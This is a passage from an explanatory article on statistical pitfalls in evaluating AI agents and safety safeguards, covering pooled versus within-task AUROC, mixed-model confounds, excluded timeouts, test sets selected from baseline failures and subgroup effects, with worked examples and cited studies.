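That test could easily miss a modest signal about individual runs. Same-issue pairs are only 0.34% of the total, so ranking all of them correctly, instead of half, would by itself raise the pooled AUROC by only 0.0017. A strong signal would also improve comparisons between issues, so the result is good evidence against a strong signal. For weaker signals, the comparison within issues is more informative. In that comparison, the same predictor changed the AUROC by −0.011 (95% interval −0.024 to 0.002).

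However, each model had tried each issue only once, so the researchers couldn't compare a model's good and bad runs on the same issue. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) could make that comparison in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, because they used collections of runs in which the same model attempts the same task several times. The largest collection has 80,036 runs by three Llama models. The two studies share an author, so they aren't fully independent. But other researchers have found a similar gap in models that reason through questions without tools. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt a published method that predicts success from a model's internal activity after its first four tokens. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examined how well a model's certainty distinguishes correct answers from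 wrong ones.

| Study | What the score uses | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and Assunção | Difficulty only | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Shi and Assunção | The run up to step 20 | 0.63 | 0.61 (between different models) |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | Difficulty only | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | The first five turns of the run | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Bulut | Internal activity after four tokens | 0.85 | 0.50 |
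| *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* | The model's certainty | 0.80 | 0.58 |

Both studies of agents found that pooled scores mostly reflect task difficulty and that the early part of a run does little to predict how it will end. They differ on whether the run ever adds predictive information. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the AUROC within a task rose to 0.65 after 20 turns for the Llama models but stayed at about 0.50 for a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder. Across 17 models in another collection, failures were easier to predict for weaker models. Shi and Assunção may have found so little gain because the seven models they studied are recent and mostly succeed.

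In that collection of 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found a larger gain. A baseline that used the outcomes of the model's other attempts at the task had a pooled AUROC of 0.894, and adding the current run raised it to 0.923. But this used the complete run, which is available only once it is too late to intervene. The baseline was also noisy because each model made only about three attempts per task, which leaves about two for estimating the difficulty. Some of the 0.029 gain could therefore come from information about the task that the baseline would have captured with more attempts.

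A high pooled AUROC can still be useful for deciding which tasks to attempt. In simulations that replayed recorded runs of one model with a budget of 2 million tokens, choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success and token use solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 when working through them in turn. The simulation knew each task's average token use in advance, so the advantage might be smaller in practice. Stopping bad runs early is much harder. In similar simulations, it helped only when the AUROC within a task was about 0.84 to 0.93, but the early predictors had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55.

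The company's signal could have the same weakness. If it only detected that a conversation was about chemistry, and harmful conversations were more common among chemistry conversations, it would raise the pooled AUROC without helping to tell a dangerous chemistry question from a student's homework.

### Unequal models and missing runs

Mixing strong and weak models can create an apparent signal even within a task. In Shi and Assunção's data, a score based only on which model was running had an AUROC of 0.72 within issues, higher than the 0.60 to 0.61 of the predictors that used the content of the run. The predictors were not given the models' names, but their scores followed the models' overall ranking, so they had apparently learned to recognise weak models instead of bad runs. Their AUROC was 0.68 to 0.69 when the generally weaker model had failed and the stronger one had succeeded, but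 about 0.42, worse than chance, when the stronger model had failed and the weaker one had succeeded.

A pool of models can also exaggerate the benefit of switching between them. The best of the seven models solved 76.8% of the issues, while 86.8% were solved by at least one model. This 10-point gap may overstate the gain from sending each issue to the right model, because Shi and Assunção found gaps about as large in simulations where the models ranked in the same order on every issue and a weaker model could win only by luck. When they trained a router to choose a model for each new issue, it gained 0.4 points over the best single model (95% interval −1.8 to 2.9).

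Excluding runs also changes the make-up of the sample. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, and a new version solves 57 but runs out of time on 10 others. An evaluator who excludes the timeouts will report 57 of 90, or 63%, which makes a three-point loss look like a gain of about three points. Counting timeouts as failures avoids this, and is appropriate if a user would have been left without a result.

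Tests at later points in a run include fewer cases, because short runs have already ended. Among the Llama runs, 79,929 were available after two turns but only 35,554 after twenty. A predictor could therefore seem to improve just because the remaining runs were easier to judge. To check, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed a fixed group of 63,657 runs that all lasted at least ten turns. Within tasks, the AUROC still rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, so that rise was not caused by short runs dropping out.

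### Items chosen because the baseline failed

Developers often build a test from prompts that their current model handled badly. This exaggerates the gain, as does testing a safeguard only on attacks that worked without it. One reason is regression to the mean, in which cases selected for an extreme result tend to look less extreme when measured again.

Suppose a chatbot answers 800 prompts harmfully 5% of the time and another 200 prompts half the time. One run should produce about 40 harmful answers from the larger group and 100 from the smaller. The developers keep those 140 prompts as their test set, so the chatbot's failure rate on the set starts at 100%. If they run the same chatbot on the set again, about 52 of the 140 prompts (2 + 50), or 37%, will produce harmful answers, so an update that changed nothing would appear to have removed 63% of the failures.

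Running the baseline again on the selected prompts removes this error, but another bias remains. Suppose the old and new versions each fail every time on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and the two sets of prompts don't overlap. The versions are equally safe overall, but on a test built from the old version's failures, the old version scores 0% and the new one 100%. Repeating the test doesn't change these scores, because it leaves out every prompt on which the new version fails.

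OpenAI's update of October 2025 shows how much the reported gain can vary with the sample. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company explains that it built its tests around cases in which existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. It also published estimates from production traffic and ratings by clinicians. The table shows the reduction in undesired responses by each method:

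| Subject | Selected hard cases, automated grader | Production traffic | Hard cases, clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 89% (from 73% to 8%) | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 80% | 42% |

For two of the three subjects, the reduction is largest on the selected cases with an automated grader. Selection may explain part of that, but the methods also differ in other ways. The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two columns use the previous version of GPT-5 as the baseline. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, and such disagreement tends to shrink a measured difference. The production figures are the most relevant to how much users' experience changed.

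OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 still reports tests built around earlier failures, with a warning that the error rates don't represent average traffic. These tests leave room to measure progress when a model does nearly perfectly on ordinary prompts, but they seem to be poor at forecasting what will happen after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations from an earlier deployment, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next response. For GPT-5.4, they looked at kinds of undesired behaviour whose rate in production had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54%, little better than guessing, for a method based on challenging prompts.

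### Groups with opposite effects

An average can be positive because the groups that benefit are more common in the sample. The company's safeguard cut harmful answers from 60 to 45 on 500 prompts. Suppose 400 of those prompts were in English and 100 in other languages:

| Prompts | Harmful without safeguard | Harmful with safeguard | Change | Turned safe | Turned harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
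| 400 in English | 48 (12%) | 28 (7%) | −5 points | 22 | 2 |
| 100 in other languages | 12 (12%) | 17 (17%) | +5 points | 3 | 8 |

The overall drop of three points applies only to traffic that is 80% English. With equal numbers of prompts in each group there would be no drop, and if 80% of the traffic were in other languages, the rate of harmful answers would rise by three points.

Taken alone, the rise in other languages could be chance (exact McNemar P = 0.23), but it matters when testing whether the safeguard works differently in the two groups. Of the 24 English prompts that flipped, 22 turned safe, compared with 3 of the 11 in other languages (Fisher's exact test, P < 0.001). If the company had planned this comparison, it would have strong evidence that the effect differs between the groups, but it still couldn't say that the safeguard does harm in either one.

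An average across categories can hide differences between them. In the addendum to the GPT-5 system card, safety scores rose in 12 of 13 categories, but the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. OpenAI doesn't report the number of prompts or a confidence interval for that category, so the fall may be noise.

### Checking how far the gain depends on the sample

The average gain across those 13 categories is 13.2 points. Two of them, mental health and emotional reliance, were new tests on subjects the update was meant to improve. Without those two, the average gain is 5.4 points. An evaluator can check any result this way by removing one source of cases at a time, such as a benchmark, an attack template or a language, and recalculating the gain. If the system learned from the same sources, the evaluator should also retrain it with each source left out in turn and test it on that source.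 A gain that disappears in that test may come from features specific to the source.

When the gain differs between groups, the evaluator should publish it for each group and state the mix behind any average. The company could report its safeguard's effect separately for English and for other languages, then average the two for each product, weighted by that product's traffic in each language group. For its classifier, it could report the gain in net benefit at prevalences of 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%. Readers with a different mix can then calculate their own average, if the effect within each group holds for their users.

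If a score is meant to provide information about individual runs, the evaluator should compare runs of the same model on the same task and report how many tasks the comparison used. Only tasks with at least one success and one failure contribute. If the model succeeds at a rate q, the chance of seeing both in r attempts is 1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ. A task that the model solves 90% of the time has a 27% chance of contributing with three attempts and a 65% chance with ten, so this test needs many repeated runs.

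A reference predictor that uses no information from the run takes less compute, because it needs no repeated attempts. Bulut built one for mathematics problems from facts such as the topic, the difficulty level, the length of the text and which model was answering. On held-out problems it had an AUROC of 0.83, and adding signals from the first 512 tokens of the model's reasoning raised this by 0.026 (95% interval −0.054 to +0.167). The test set was small, so a moderate gain is still possible, but a pooled score of 0.85 looks much less impressive next to a baseline of 0.83. For the company's classifier, the equivalent would be a predictor that uses only the topic and language of each conversation.

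Any cases that the evaluator selected by their results need fresh data, as do prompts whose answers flipped. Bulut picked out 148 test conditions in which a model had solved a problem in one, two or three of four attempts. In four new attempts, only 58% of them again gave a mixture of successes and failures. Shi and Assunção took the same approach with repeated runs by two Llama models, using half of the runs to choose the better model for each issue and the other half to test that choice. Choosing separately for each issue gained 0.09 points over always using the model that was better overall (95% interval −0.36 to 0.63). The weaker model did have real strengths on some issues. When it had won on an issue in the first half, it won again in the second half 44% of the time, compared with the 19% expected from luck. But it won in both halves on only about 15 of the 522 issues, too few to raise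 the overall success rate by much.
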